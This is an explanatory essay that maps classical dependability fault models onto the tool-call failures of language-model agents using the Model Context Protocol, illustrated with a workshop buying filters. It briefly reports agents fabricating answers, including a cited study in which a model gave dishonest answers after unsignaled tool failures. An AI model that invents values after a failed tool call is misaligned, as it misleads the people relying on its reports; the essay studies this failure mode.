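# Dependability fault models and the tool failures of language-model agents

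## Faults, errors and failures at the boundary between an agent and a tool

Dependability is the branch of computer engineering that deals with how far users can rely on a computer system. Memory chips decay, networks lose messages and programmers make mistakes, so an engineer who wants the whole system to keep working has to state which component failures it should cope with. This statement is called a fault model. The usual fault models range from mild to severe. In the mildest, a failed component simply stops. In more severe models, it may drop requests, answer late or answer wrongly. In the most severe, which many authors call Byzantine, it may do anything.

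Researchers developed these models for processors and for servers that exchange messages. The same problem now arises for language-model agents. An agent is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) running in a loop. It chooses an action, reads the result, and repeats this until a task is done. Most of its actions are calls to other programs. Those programs fail in all the ways these models describe, and the agent has to work with whatever they return.

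### What crosses the boundary

A tool call is one structured request from an agent to an outside program, such as a database, a web service, a browser or another model, together with the result or error the program returns. Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools. The *Tools* page of the MCP specification (2026) describes the full exchange.

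Tool use involves two programs besides the model, a client that belongs to the agent and a server that offers the tools. The client first requests a list of tools from the server. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which formally specifies the fields a request may contain and their types. An entry may also include an output schema, which does the same for the reply. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, the client sends them, and the server returns text, structured data or both, along with a flag named `isError`. The client then adds the reply to the model's context window, which is the text available to the model when it chooses its next step.

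Servers using the Model Context Protocol report errors in two ways. If the tool itself fails (a service behind it is down, a date is in the past, a business rule forbids the request), the server sends an ordinary reply with the error flag set and an explanation in words. Clients should pass this text to the model so that it can correct the request and try again. If the request is malformed or names a tool that does not exist, the server sends a protocol error instead. The specification lets clients choose whether to pass protocol errors to the model, so the information it receives about a broken server depends on the client. *Errors*, a page of the protocol's documentation for programmers who write servers, states instead that protocol errors never reach the model.

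An accepted change to the Model Context Protocol, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, also moved errors about invalid arguments from the protocol route to the ordinary reply. The reasoning was that a model can correct its own request only if the error message reaches its context window.

The model receives only the tool's name, description and schemas before the call and the reply after it. It does not receive the code, logs or database behind the tool.

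Suppose the manager of a small workshop tells an agent to buy 40 filters at under 12 euros each. The agent has a price tool that takes an item number and returns a unit price, an order tool that places orders with the supplier, and a browser that can open the supplier's web page. The order tool works like the shopping basket that the Model Context Protocol specification gives as an example. One call opens a basket and returns an identifier, which the model must include in later calls to add items. The server stores the basket's contents, so part of the agent's unfinished work is on a machine that the agent cannot inspect.

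### System, service, user and specification

A joint committee of two professional bodies began to settle the vocabulary for these problems in 1980, long before language-model agents. That work led to the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. The paper defines a system as anything that interacts with other things, such as a chip, a program or a person. A system's components are themselves systems, and the division stops where an observer cannot see a component's internal structure or has no reason to examine it. The price tool is a single component to the workshop's agent, but the programmer who maintains it sees a web server, a store of saved prices and a connection to the supplier.

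A service is a system's behaviour as its user perceives it, and a user is any other system that receives the service. The agent is the price tool's user, and the manager is the agent's user. Avižienis and colleagues divide the provider's state into an external part, which the user can perceive at the service interface, and an internal part, which the user cannot. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) apply this scheme to MCP and treat the tool-call exchange as the service interface. Under this interpretation, the reply is part of the tool's external state, and the saved prices and code are part of its internal state.

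A system's function is what its makers intend it to do, and its functional specification is a description of that function, which can differ from what they intended. For an agent, a tool's specification amounts to its description and schemas, often a sentence and a handful of fields. A weather tool in the Model Context Protocol specification has the description "Get current weather information for a location", and its sample reply gives 72°F, although the tool's definition doesn't mention a unit. A second version of the tool has an output schema with a note that the temperature is in Celsius. But the note is prose attached to a field whose formal type is just "number", so a reply of 72, meant as Fahrenheit, would pass validation against the schema.

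### From a forgotten line of code to a failed purchase

Service is correct when it implements the system's function. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of a system's total state that may lead to a later failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The cause is "adjudged" because causes have causes of their own, and somebody has to decide where to stop tracing them back. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, at which point it becomes active.

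In the workshop's purchase, the sequence could run like this:

1. A programmer made the price tool save every price it fetches, to spare the supplier repeated requests, and forgot to make the saved prices expire. This is the fault. While the supplier charges 11.40 euros for the filter, the saved price is right and the fault lies dormant.
2. On Monday the supplier raises the price to 13.10 euros. The saved 11.40 is now a false record inside the tool, which makes it an error. No user has perceived anything yet.
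3. On Tuesday the agent asks for the price, and the tool returns 11.40 euros in the right format and without an error flag. The error has reached the service interface, and the tool has failed.
4. For the agent, the tool's failure is an external fault, a cause of trouble from beyond its own boundary.
5. The client adds the reply to the context window. The false price is now part of the agent's own state, so the agent contains an error. The model works out that 40 filters will cost 456 euros, comfortably below the 480 that the manager's limit implies.
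6. The agent places the order and the supplier charges 524 euros. The manager asked for filters at under 12 euros and has bought them at 13.10. The agent has failed.

The sequence can continue, since the agent's failure is an external fault for the workshop, whose accounts now contain an unexpected entry. Faults can also pass from the agent to the tool. If the agent asks for 400 filters when the manager wanted 40, the order tool receives an external fault. MCP requires servers to validate their inputs, but a type check would accept the wrong quantity.

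An error does not always become a failure. According to Avižienis and colleagues, this depends partly on the system's structure, especially any redundancy in it. If the agent also opens the supplier's web page and finds 13.10 there, it has a second source for the price and a chance to stop. If the order tool takes a maximum price as an argument, it can refuse the order. The outcome also depends on what the system does next. The faulty part of the state may never be used if the manager cancels the purchase, or it may be overwritten if the agent asks again after someone has cleared the saved prices. An error can also be harmless by luck. If the new price had been 11.80, the context window would have held a false number, but the manager would still have got filters for under 12 euros.

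Avižienis and colleagues hold that an external fault harms a system only if the system already contains a vulnerability, which they define as an internal fault that lets the external one do damage. If the agent places an order based on a single unchecked price, its builder therefore has a fault to repair, as well as the tool's programmer. They also define trust as "accepted dependence". A user trusts a provider to the extent that it has no means of tolerating the provider's failures, perhaps without anyone having thought about it. By that measure, the workshop's agent trusts the price tool completely.

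It matters a great deal whether a tool reports its own failures. Suppose the price tool had instead replied with an error message because the supplier's system was down. The tool would still have failed and the agent would still have met an external fault, but the text in the agent's context window would have been true. An error would arise in the agent only if the model then mishandled that text, for example by filling in a remembered or invented price.

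The sequence also makes the service interface a sensible place to study tool failures, because the agent sees only the reply. A missing expiry rule, a corrupted database and a typing mistake at the supplier can all produce the same 11.40, and the agent can't tell them apart. Iannillo and colleagues use this in their experiments by deliberately causing faults between the agent and the server rather than inside the server, which gives them more control for less effort.

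### When the specification is at fault

According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail by departing from its functional specification, or by complying with a specification that does not adequately describe what the system is for.

The stale price is a failure of the first kind if the tool's description promised the current price. For the second kind, suppose that the saved prices do expire and 11.40 euros is the correct price before tax. With tax at 20 per cent, the manager pays 13.68 euros. The tool has done what its description says, "returns the unit price in euros", but if its makers meant it to tell buyers what they would pay, it has still failed, and the fault is an omission in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues also count misinterpretations, unwarranted assumptions, inconsistencies and typing mistakes as specification faults. They accept that people may recognise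 such a failure only afterwards, by its consequences, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

The tool's author could argue that the tool was meant for accountants, who work with prices before tax, so it did its job and the mistake lies with whoever gave it to a purchasing agent. Comparing the tool's response with the schema or the full description does not settle this dispute. Settling it requires knowing what the tool was for, which may not be written down anywhere the agent can read.

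Iannillo and colleagues define a service failure slightly differently, as a deviation from what the client expects. The two definitions usually give the same result, and the difference doesn't affect their experiments, because the researchers take a reply from a working tool and then corrupt it. But if a tool returns the price before tax to an agent that expects the full price, that is a failure by their definition, even if the tool did everything its makers intended. The 2004 definition is safer for deciding who should repair what, but the client's expectation is closer to what an agent's builders have to worry about.

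Specification faults probably cause a larger share of failures for agents than for the systems dependability research first studied. The maker of an aircraft's control system can write the specification for both sides of an interface, whereas an agent's tools mostly come from third parties. Avižienis and colleagues warned that the specifications of bought-in components "may be incomplete or even incorrect". A supplier's web page is the extreme case, since it has no schema and was written for human customers. If the page advertises a filter "from 10.90 euros" but that price requires an order of 500, a person would check the conditions and an agent might not. It is hard to say whether the page has then failed, because the supplier never promised to serve agents.

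### Fault model and failure model

The literature uses both "fault model" and "failure model", often for the same thing. Gärtner, in *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* (1999), complains of "considerable ambiguity" in the meaning of "fault" and "failure". He repeats Flaviu Cristian's remark that what one person calls a failure, a second calls a fault and a third calls an error. Gärtner lists crash and Byzantine behaviour as "fault models", while Schneider, in a survey of one general method for building fault-tolerant services, lists Byzantine behaviour as one of two "failure models". The lecture slides *Fundamental Distributed System Models*, which follow a textbook by Coulouris, Dollimore and Kindberg, describe a failure model as a specification of faults.

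The failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it, so both terms can describe the same event. When a price tool returns a wrong number, someone describing the tool sees a failure, while someone designing the agent around it sees a fault to tolerate.

To remedy this, Gärtner drops the word "error" and formally defines a fault as an additional program action that changes the program's state in an unwanted but possible way. A crash, for instance, is an action that sets the variable `up` to false, and normal actions can run only while `up` is true. A set of such actions is a fault class, and a designer can then reason about the faulty program with the same methods as about the sound one. The price tool's fault could be modeled as an action that replaces the right price with another number.

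From here on, "fault model" means a statement of which component failures a system is assumed to face. Gärtner notes that authors have traditionally sorted these faults by the behaviour that results, although the name suggests a list of causes. A fault model for the price tool would state that the tool may return a wrong price, return a price late, or return nothing. It would not mention causes such as saved prices or expiry.

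## The classical hierarchy from crash to arbitrary failure

The standard names for a wrong price, a late price and no price come from Flaviu Cristian's 1991 classification of server failures. Cristian wrote for designers of distributed systems, in which computers work together by exchanging messages.

Cristian uses "server" for any hardware or software that performs the operations of a service. A server must respond to each request, and the response includes both its output and any change to its own state. When an agent adds 40 filters to a basket, for example, the order tool must both put the filters in the basket and send a confirmation. Cristian assumes that the specification covers both parts of the response and sets the time interval in which they must happen. A server fails when it does not behave as specified.

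### The classes of failure

An omission failure occurs when a server does not respond to a request. In a timing failure, the response is correct but comes outside the permitted interval. In a response failure, the server either returns the wrong output (a value failure) or changes its state incorrectly (a state transition failure). In a crash failure, the server omits one response and all later ones until it restarts. Cristian divides crashes further by how much of its earlier state the server retains when it restarts.

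| Class | What the server does | Computing example | Purchasing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission failure | Does not respond to a request | A network occasionally loses a message but never delays one | The price tool never answers a question about the filter |
| Early timing failure | Responds correctly but too soon | A fast timer makes a processor act before it should | The order tool sends on Thursday an order that the manager scheduled for Friday |
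| Late timing failure (performance failure) | Responds correctly but too late | An overloaded network takes too long to deliver a message | The right price arrives after the client has stopped waiting |
| Value failure | Returns a wrong output | A search "finds" a key that nobody put in the table | The price tool returns 11.40 euros when the supplier charges 13.10 |
| State transition failure | Changes its state wrongly | A file server deletes the wrong file | The order tool confirms 40 filters but puts 400 in the basket |
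| Amnesia crash | Restarts in a fixed initial state | An operating system reboots with empty memory | The order tool comes back without any baskets |
| Partial-amnesia crash | Keeps part of its state and resets the rest | A database recovers its completed transactions but not the unfinished ones | The order tool keeps submitted orders but loses open baskets |
| Pause crash | Restarts in the state it had before the crash | A frozen virtual machine resumes where it stopped | The order tool goes silent for ten minutes and returns with the basket intact |
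| Halting crash | Never restarts | A processor burns out | The supplier shuts down its ordering service for good |

Timing failures exist only where somebody has set a time limit. A tool's description and schemas usually don't contain one, so in practice a reply is late when it exceeds the client's own timeout. While the client is waiting, it can't tell a slow reply from an omission or a crash.

### Failure semantics

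A programmer who writes recovery code needs to know which failures to prepare for. Cristian therefore proposes that a server's specification describe the failures users are likely to observe as well as the correct behaviours. He calls these failures the server's failure semantics.

A network that sometimes loses messages but almost never delays or corrupts them has omission failure semantics. If it may also deliver messages late, it has omission/performance failure semantics, where the slash means that either class of failure can occur. Cristian calls this a weaker failure semantics because it allows more behaviours, so the user can rely on less. The weakest is arbitrary failure semantics, which allows any behaviour. "Almost never" has to mean a probability low enough for the system that uses the network, a requirement studied in research on assumption coverage.

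A stronger guarantee generally takes more resources to provide. To rule out corrupted messages, a network's designer adds error-detecting codes, which are extra bits that reveal most accidental changes. Ruling out late messages as well requires a network that limits how long a computer waits for its turn to send, and operating software that limits how long each message takes to process. One way to build a processor with crash failure semantics uses twice the hardware for the same work. Two processors run the same instructions, compare their results after each one, and both stop if the results differ.

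Components with strong failure semantics can be worth the expense because they make the rest of the system easier to build. Cristian gives the example of a storage service that has to survive the failure of any one of its storage units. If units can fail only by omitting a reply, two are enough. The service writes every value to both and reads from one, then reads from the other if the first doesn't reply. But if a unit can also return a wrong value, two units may disagree and the service can't determine which is right. It then needs three units and a majority vote on every read, which makes it slower and more expensive.

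A group of servers that only crash or answer late can return the fastest answer, so it needs k + 1 members to survive k failures. If members can fail arbitrarily, the group has to take a majority vote, which requires 2k + 1 members. Cristian cites measurements in which managing pairs of servers with crash/performance semantics took as little as 15 per cent of a system's total throughput, while managing groups with arbitrary failure semantics took up to 80 per cent. These figures come from different systems, so they give only a rough idea of the gap.

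Cristian concludes that a small investment at a low level, such as better error-correcting codes in the storage units, can often bring large savings at higher levels. He also warns against investing too much there, since the higher levels may need their own redundancy anyway and would then duplicate the low-level work.

### What a client can conclude from silence

To show how the assumed failures affect a program, Cristian uses the example of a client that sends a request over a network link and waits. Let d be the longest time the link takes to carry the request, and p the longest time the server takes to receive it, process it and reply. The client waits for 2(d + p), which leaves some margin because a round trip should take at most 2d + p when everything works. If the link to the price tool takes up to one second and the tool up to three, the client waits eight seconds.

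If the link and the server can suffer only omission failures, eight seconds of silence means that no reply to the client's request will ever come. The client can then send a new request and discard the old one, because any later reply must answer the new request.

If replies can also be late, the client can't draw that conclusion, because a missing reply may be lost or still on its way. If the client sends a new request after eight seconds and receives a reply one second later, that reply could belong to either request. The client therefore has to keep some record, such as a sequence number for each request, to recognise and discard late replies.

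A client designed to handle only omissions can give the model wrong data when a reply is late. Suppose the client stops waiting for the price of the filter after eight seconds and requests the price of a gasket instead. A second later the filter's price, "11.40", arrives, and the client passes it to the model as the price of the gasket. The price tool's answer was correct but late, and the model now has a wrong price for the gasket in its context window.

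Even with sequence numbers, some requests are unsafe to repeat. Asking for a price twice changes nothing, but if an order arrives and the link loses the order tool's confirmation, sending the order again may buy the filters twice. To prevent this, the server must recognise the repeated order and carry it out only once.

The recovery code grows further when several servers have to agree on which of them has failed. Hiltunen, Immanuel and Schlichting (1999), in *Supporting Customized Failure Models for Distributed Software*, built a system in which a designer can choose separate software modules for different classes of failure:

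- If a server crashes, every other server eventually notices the silence, so they don't need to consult each other.
- If a server omits messages to only some of the others, those that notice have to tell the rest.
- If a server fails to receive messages, it may wrongly blame the senders. The same can happen if its clock runs fast and it stops waiting too soon. The group then needs a majority vote before it excludes anyone.
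- If a server can behave arbitrarily, it may impersonate another, so the servers sign their messages and use more elaborate agreement protocols.

### The chain of inclusions

Many authors arrange the classes in a chain in which each one contains those before it. Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, in *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing*, a survey from 1993, give this version, where ⊂ means "is contained in":

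fail-stop ⊂ crash ⊂ omission ⊂ timing ⊂ incorrect computation ⊂ authenticated Byzantine ⊂ Byzantine

A fail-stop processor halts and alerts the others. Incorrect computation means failing to produce the correct result from correct inputs. An authenticated Byzantine processor can do anything except alter a signed message without detection, and a processor in the last class can do that too.

The chain is useful because a method that tolerates one class also tolerates every class inside it, as long as the number of failures stays within the method's limit. So a client that can handle all timing failures can also handle omissions. A designer who is unsure between two neighbouring classes can choose the larger one and accept the extra overhead.

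But whether each class contains the one before it depends on the definitions. Barborak and colleagues define a timing fault as finishing a task too early, too late or never, which makes an omission a special case. *Failure modes in distributed systems*, a blog post that summarises a textbook on real-time systems, likewise treats an omission as an "infinitely late" reply. Under Cristian's definitions the two classes don't overlap, because a timing failure requires a correct response and an omission gives no response. This is why he needs the combined term "omission/performance".

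The step from timing to incorrect computation also depends on a broad definition. Barborak and colleagues include timing faults because they count a result delivered at the wrong time as a miscalculation. But a price tool can return a wrong price promptly or the right price an hour late, so either problem can occur without the other. Hiltunen and colleagues treat time and value as independent, and their system lets a designer combine a module for wrong values with one for any of the timing-related classes.

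### Why amnesia breaks the chain

Wider definitions can fix those two steps, but the step from crash to omission has a more serious problem. Cristian points out that pause crashes and halting crashes are kinds of omission failure, since the user sees only missing responses. The same is true of any crash of a server that keeps no state between requests. Amnesia and partial-amnesia crashes are generally not omission failures, because the server starts responding again after losing some or all of its state.

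Suppose the agent has opened basket 17 when the order tool crashes and restarts with no baskets. At best, the tool rejects the agent's next request because basket 17 no longer exists. But if the tool has restarted its numbering from 1 and given number 17 to another customer, the agent may add 40 filters to that customer's basket. Code that only handles missing replies can't prevent this, because the tool answers every request after the restart.

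Barborak and colleagues count the loss of internal state as a crash fault but place crash faults inside omission faults, which does not fit Cristian's definitions. Gärtner complains that such small differences have prevented a common understanding of even simple fault models.

The difference has caused errors in published work. *Providing Stable Storage for the Diskless Crash-Recovery Failure Model* (Michael, Ports and colleagues, 2016) compares processes that save their state to disk with processes that keep it only in memory. A process that saves every change before it sends anything can return in its old state after a crash. It has then only missed some messages, which an algorithm designed for unreliable networks can handle. A process that kept its state only in memory loses it in the crash and may break a promise it made earlier.

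Michael and colleagues found this problem in three protocols for keeping copies of a service consistent, among them a revised version of Viewstamped Replication. In that protocol, one copy acts as leader, and the others can replace it by moving to a new numbered period called a view. Once a copy has sent its records to the leader of a new view, it must not accept operations in the old one. With three copies, A, B and C, the failure can happen as follows:

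1. A announces that it wants to start a new view, but the network delays the message. A crashes, asks the others for the current state, and rejoins the old view.
2. A's message reaches B. Together with B's own vote this makes a majority, so B sends its records to the new leader, C. The network delays this message too, and B crashes and rejoins the old view.
3. A and B accept a new operation in the old view. They are a majority, so the operation succeeds and C does not hear of it.
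4. C suspects that A has failed and takes over, using its own records and B's delayed message. Neither contains the operation, so the new leader has lost something that the service had already accepted.

Every copy followed the protocol and none sent a corrupted message. Two crashes with loss of memory and some network delays were enough.

### Fail-stop processors

Fail-stop failure is the mildest class in the chain. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, proposed a processor that halts in response to any internal failure before the effects become visible. A year later, Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, defined it by three properties:

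- The processor halts instead of making a wrong change of state that other processors could see.
- Any other processor can detect that it has failed and halted.
- Part of its storage, called stable storage, survives every failure, and other processors can always read it.

An ordinary crash need not be reliably detectable by other processors or leave saved state in stable storage. Other processors may have to infer the crash from a missed deadline, and if their clocks disagree, one may decide the processor has halted while another does not. Stable storage limits the damage from amnesia because another processor can read the saved state and continue the work.

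These properties make it simple to plan for failures. If an application needs N fail-stop processors, N + f of them can survive f failures, as long as the programs save enough state to stable storage for another processor to take over.

But real processors do not have these properties, and Schneider considers most real processors poor approximations. His own approximation runs the program on k + 1 processors and keeps 2k + 1 copies of the stable storage. A storage copy accepts a change only if all k + 1 processors request the same one. Otherwise it signals them to halt and records the failure. This works for up to k failures. Even k = 1 requires two copies of the program and three of the storage, so the mildest kind of failure is expensive to implement. Schneider adds that no finite amount of hardware can guarantee perfect fail-stop behaviour, because enough simultaneous failures could disable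 every check.

A fail-stop price tool would shut down before returning an outdated price, and clients could detect that it had failed. But it would first have to recognize that the price was outdated, which the workshop's price tool cannot do.

### How a failure changes class between levels

The class of a failure can change as its effects move from one server to the next. Cristian's example is a network with two layers. The lower layer, which transmits the physical signal, corrupts two bits of a message. This is a value failure. The layer above uses a code that detects errors of up to two bits, so it discards the message. A user of the upper layer never receives the message and sees an omission failure, which the sender can deal with by sending the message again. If noise changes three bits, the code may miss the error, and the wrong message can reach the user.

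A component's failure can also cause a more severe failure in a component that depends on it. Cristian describes a clock that crashes and keeps showing the same time. A communication server uses this clock to put different timestamps on messages sent at different times. After the crash, the server gives every message the same timestamp, which may count as an arbitrary failure under the server's own specification.

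For this reason Cristian holds that a failure can be classified only relative to a specification at a given level of abstraction. Whether the stopped clock has crashed or is giving wrong answers depends on whose specification applies.

The workshop's price tool could change the class of a failure in either direction. Suppose the supplier's system does not respond, and the price tool returns its saved price of 11.40 euros. If the real price is now 13.10, the tool has turned the supplier's omission into a value failure. If the tool checks the age of the saved price and returns an error message instead, the agent gets no price but can detect that it is missing. The client can also change the class. If it discards every reply that takes longer than eight seconds, it turns a late price from the tool into an omission for the model.

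The upper level can hide some failures completely. Cristian says that a server masks a component's failure when the server still provides its own service correctly. It may repeat the request, if the failure is likely to be temporary, or ask another component. In this hierarchical masking, the server's own code has to respond to each failure that it learns of from an error message or an expired time limit. When a group of servers masks a member's failure, as with the three storage units, the group's users do not have to do anything.

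IBM's MVS operating system combined several levels of masking on machines with more than one processor. When a processor detected a damaged value in one of its registers (its internal memory cells), it retried from its last saved state. If that worked, the machine logged the event and the programs continued. If it did not, the processor reported a crash to the operating system, which could restart the affected program on another processor from an earlier saved point. If every attempt failed, the operating system crashed. A single damaged register could therefore cause anything from no failure visible to the user to the loss of the whole system.

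When masking does not work, Cristian recommends that a server return to a consistent state before it reports the failure. A server is simplest for its users when it either provides its normal service or reports an error and leaves its state unchanged. If the order tool works this way, an error message means the basket is as it was before the request, so the agent can safely try again. The error flag in the Model Context Protocol does not by itself guarantee this, because a tool can set the flag after it has put some of the filters in the basket.

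Masking a failure also requires detecting it. Cristian writes that a server that depends on a component with arbitrary failure semantics will probably have them too, unless it can check the component's results. He calls such checks "very cumbersome" and says that designers prefer components that only crash, omit responses or answer late. People who build agents often don't have that choice, because they mostly work with other people's tools.

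## Failure domain, detectability and consistency of tool outputs

Cristian's classes describe what a server does but not whether it reports its own failure. Avižienis and colleagues treat reporting separately, describing every failure from four viewpoints: its domain (what is wrong with the service), its detectability (whether the service reports the problem), its consistency (whether all users perceive the same thing) and its consequences.

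### Domain

A service has a content failure when it delivers wrong information, and a timing failure when it delivers information too early or too late. When both content and timing are wrong, Avižienis and colleagues distinguish halt failures from erratic failures. In a halt failure, the service's external state stops changing, so users can no longer perceive any activity. Silence, with no output at all, is a special case. In an erratic failure, the service keeps running but delivers wrong information at the wrong times. Their example is "babbling", as when a faulty machine floods a network with meaningless messages.

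A halted service can therefore keep producing output, as long as the output never changes. A thermometer whose display is stuck at 21 degrees has halted. So has a price tool that lost its connection to the supplier months ago and answers every question about the filter with 11.40 euros. An agent that receives 11.40 three days in a row can't tell whether the tool has halted or the supplier has kept the price the same.

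These categories only partly match Cristian's. His value failure is a content failure, and a server's permanent crash is a silent failure. But the 2004 scheme has no separate category for a single missing reply. Powell (2004), in the lecture slides *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, does list omission separately from stopping and from early or late timing. Cristian's state transition failure also has no clear counterpart in the scheme. If the order tool confirms 40 filters but puts 400 in the basket, the confirmation is a content failure, but the wrong basket remains part of the tool's internal state until somebody checks it.

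### Values outside the code and values inside it

Powell divides wrong values into two kinds. A "non-code" value lies outside the set that sender and receiver have agreed to permit. A receiver that knows the set can recognise the failure from the value alone, so Powell labels it signaled. An arbitrary value may lie inside the set, where it looks correct, and he labels it non-signaled.

A tool's output schema defines the set of permitted outputs. Suppose the price tool's schema requires a `unit_price` field containing a non-negative number. A schema check rejects "N/A", −3 and any reply that lacks the field. It accepts 11.40, 13.10 and 0, even if the supplier charges a different price.

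A programmer can exclude some wrong values by narrowing the permitted set, for example by requiring the currency field to contain "EUR". But no sensible schema can exclude 11.40, which was the right answer last week and may be right again next month. Whether a reply is correct depends on the particular request and the state of the world at that moment, and a schema only describes which replies are acceptable in general.

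Even a value outside the permitted set reaches the model if nobody checks it. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to follow a tool's output schema but only recommends that clients validate the reply. Powell's label "signaled" therefore depends on a check that an agent's client may not perform.

Powell further divides arbitrary values into wrong data and wrong metadata, such as a false sender or a false time of creation. The outdated price fits the second category fairly well, because the supplier did charge 11.40 euros on Friday and the error is presenting that price as today's. If the tool returned "11.40 euros, last confirmed on Friday", the output would be true and the agent could decide whether to check further. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a signaled degraded mode, in which a service signals that it is delivering less than usual.

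### Detectability

A service can signal a failure only if it has a mechanism that checks its output. A failure is signaled if the mechanism detects it and warns the user, and unsignaled otherwise. The mechanism can also fail, either by missing a failure or by raising a false alarm.

A failure is signaled only if the service warns the user about it, whether or not an attentive user could have guessed that something was wrong. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to eight types of tool failure. Two are signaled, a server error and a timeout, both of which return the status "error". In the other six, the status is "ok", but the requested value is corrupted, redacted, outdated, cut off, missing from the reply or replaced by an empty result. A bank balance of "#Zx!!" is obviously wrong, but the failure is still unsignaled because the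 user has to infer it from the content. Models seem to respond very differently to the two kinds of failure. With an ordinary operator's prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest answers after a signaled failure, but up to 45.3 per cent of its answers were dishonest after some unsignaled ones.

False alarms can be harmful when a tool changes something. Suppose the order tool places the order and then runs into a fault while writing its own log. The Model Context Protocol's TypeScript SDK catches any exception a tool's code throws and converts it into a reply with the error flag set. The agent then receives an error for an order that went through. If it tries again, it places a second order, and the workshop gets 80 filters in total.

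A model that judges a reply for itself is also a detector and can raise false alarms. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), an experiment with deliberately broken tools, agents reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of the trials in which the call had succeeded.

### Consistency and consequences

Consistency applies only when a service has at least two users. In a consistent failure, all users perceive the same incorrect service. In an inconsistent failure, they perceive different things, and some may receive correct service. Avižienis and colleagues note that inconsistent failures are usually called "Byzantine", a narrower use of the word than "any behaviour at all". An agent that sees only the replies sent to it can't tell whether a failure is consistent or inconsistent.

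The consequences of a failure range from minor, where the harm is about as great as the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic, where the harm is vastly greater. The same wrong price could be minor for an order of 40 filters and ruinous for an order of 400,000.

### Persistence

A permanent fault stays until somebody repairs it, while a transient fault goes away by itself after a limited time. Avižienis and colleagues add a category, intermittent faults, for transient physical faults and "elusive" mistakes in a program. An elusive mistake is always present but becomes active only under a rare combination of conditions, such as heavy load and an unusual request. They group the two because, to an outside observer, both appear as occasional service failures that nobody can reproduce at will.

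Persistence is a property of faults. *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of slides by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell on the same taxonomy, lists it in the chart of faults but not in the chart of failures. It applies to tool results because a tool's failure is an external fault for the agent, and that fault can be permanent or transient.

Persistence is independent of the other viewpoints because they describe a single delivery of the service, whereas persistence describes what happens on later ones. A tool that doesn't respond may be busy for a minute, or its supplier may have closed it for good. A wrong price may disappear within the hour if saved prices expire hourly, or last for years if they never expire. An error message about a mistyped item number will recur as long as the agent repeats the same request, but one about a supplier's restart probably won't. The agent therefore can't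 tell from a failure's domain and detectability whether it will persist.

Repeating a request can help identify the kind of fault because, as Avižienis and colleagues point out, a fault is not intermittent if its error recurs. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) needed this test in *SilentProbe*, where they sent deliberately altered requests to commercial web services. HTTP has separate status codes for a bad request (400) and too many requests (429), but one vendor returned a bare 400 for both. The researchers therefore slowed down and repeated every rejected request, because a real rejection recurs every time, while one caused by a traffic limit does not.

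The test works less well for unsignaled failures. If the agent asks for the price again and gets 11.40 euros again, it still can't tell whether the price is wrong, because a correct tool would also give the same answer twice. Repeating an order may do more harm than the information justifies.

### The signals an agent can receive

A failure at the supplier passes through the price tool and the agent's client before anything reaches the model, and each step reports failure in its own way.

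**HTTP status.** A web service begins each reply with a three-digit code. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s a problem with the request, and those in the 500s a problem on the server. The code describes how the server handled the request, not whether the content is correct. If the price tool calls the supplier over HTTP, the tool receives the supplier's code, and the agent learns about it only if the tool's programmer has turned it into an error message.

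A protocol error consists of an integer code and a message. The code for an unknown tool, for example, is −32602. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) assigns no code to errors that arise inside the client, such as a timeout, and advises programmers to make these impossible to mistake for server errors. This is sensible, because an order may have gone through even though the client stopped waiting.

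A result with `isError` set to true can also carry the label "complete", which the *Overview* defines as the request having completed successfully. A monitoring program that reads only this outer label would count the failed purchase as a success. A missing flag also counts as success, according to the documentation of LLDB, a debugger that implements the protocol, so if a programmer forgets to set the flag, every call is reported as successful.

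The flag also gives a program little basis for deciding what to do next. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, provoked 21 failures on ten servers and examined what ordinary software could learn from the formal fields of each result. The fields showed that a failure had occurred in 18 cases and suggested a broad course of action in 8. They never identified a specific cause or showed whether it was safe to repeat the call. The explanatory text often contained more information, but a program has to interpret language to use it. The sample is small, and Mehan calls it illustrative.

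A client that validates a tool's replies against an output schema can signal a failure that the tool did not, but only if the reply contains a value the schema does not permit.

Some services return status 200, which signals success, with an error message such as "Service under maintenance" in the body. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), which describes a collection of add-on components for agents, calls these "soft failures" and warns that agents often mistake the message for a final answer. One of the components prompts a language model to check each reply for such text, since no code or flag marks it.

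### Signals that get lost on the way

A signal helps only if the tool sends it, the agent's framework (the program around the model, including the client) passes it on, and the model acts on it. Each step can fail separately.

Until February 2026, the agent in the code editor Zed ignored the error flag in MCP tool responses. The tools signaled their failures correctly, but the editor passed the error text to the model as the result of a successful call, with nothing to mark it as an error. Liu and Brandt (2026) fixed this with six lines of code in *agent: Check is_error flag in MCP tool responses*.

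A framework can also replace a signal with a misleading one. *Cursor keeps on validating MCP structuredContent for "isError":true*, a user's bug report from May 2026 about the code editor Cursor, describes a tool that returned an error with an explanation. Cursor checked the error against the schema for successful replies and reported a schema mismatch instead. Anyone reading that message will look for a badly formatted reply rather than the problem the tool had explained. MCP's TypeScript SDK avoids this by skipping the schema check whenever the error flag is set. The specification's passage on output schemas doesn't mention this case, so programmers could reasonably interpret it differently.

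An agent may not act on an error signal even when it arrives intact. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials, but not in the other 8.7 per cent. Agents may also lack instructions for handling a tool failure. Sethi and colleagues found no such instructions in the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks.

The detectability of a failure depends on the observer. If a client receives a protocol error and does not pass it to the model, the failure is signaled for the client but unsignaled for the model.

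### Ten tool results and a false alarm

The table below classifies results from the point of view of the agent's client. Each entry includes the cause, because the reply alone is usually not enough to fill in the columns.

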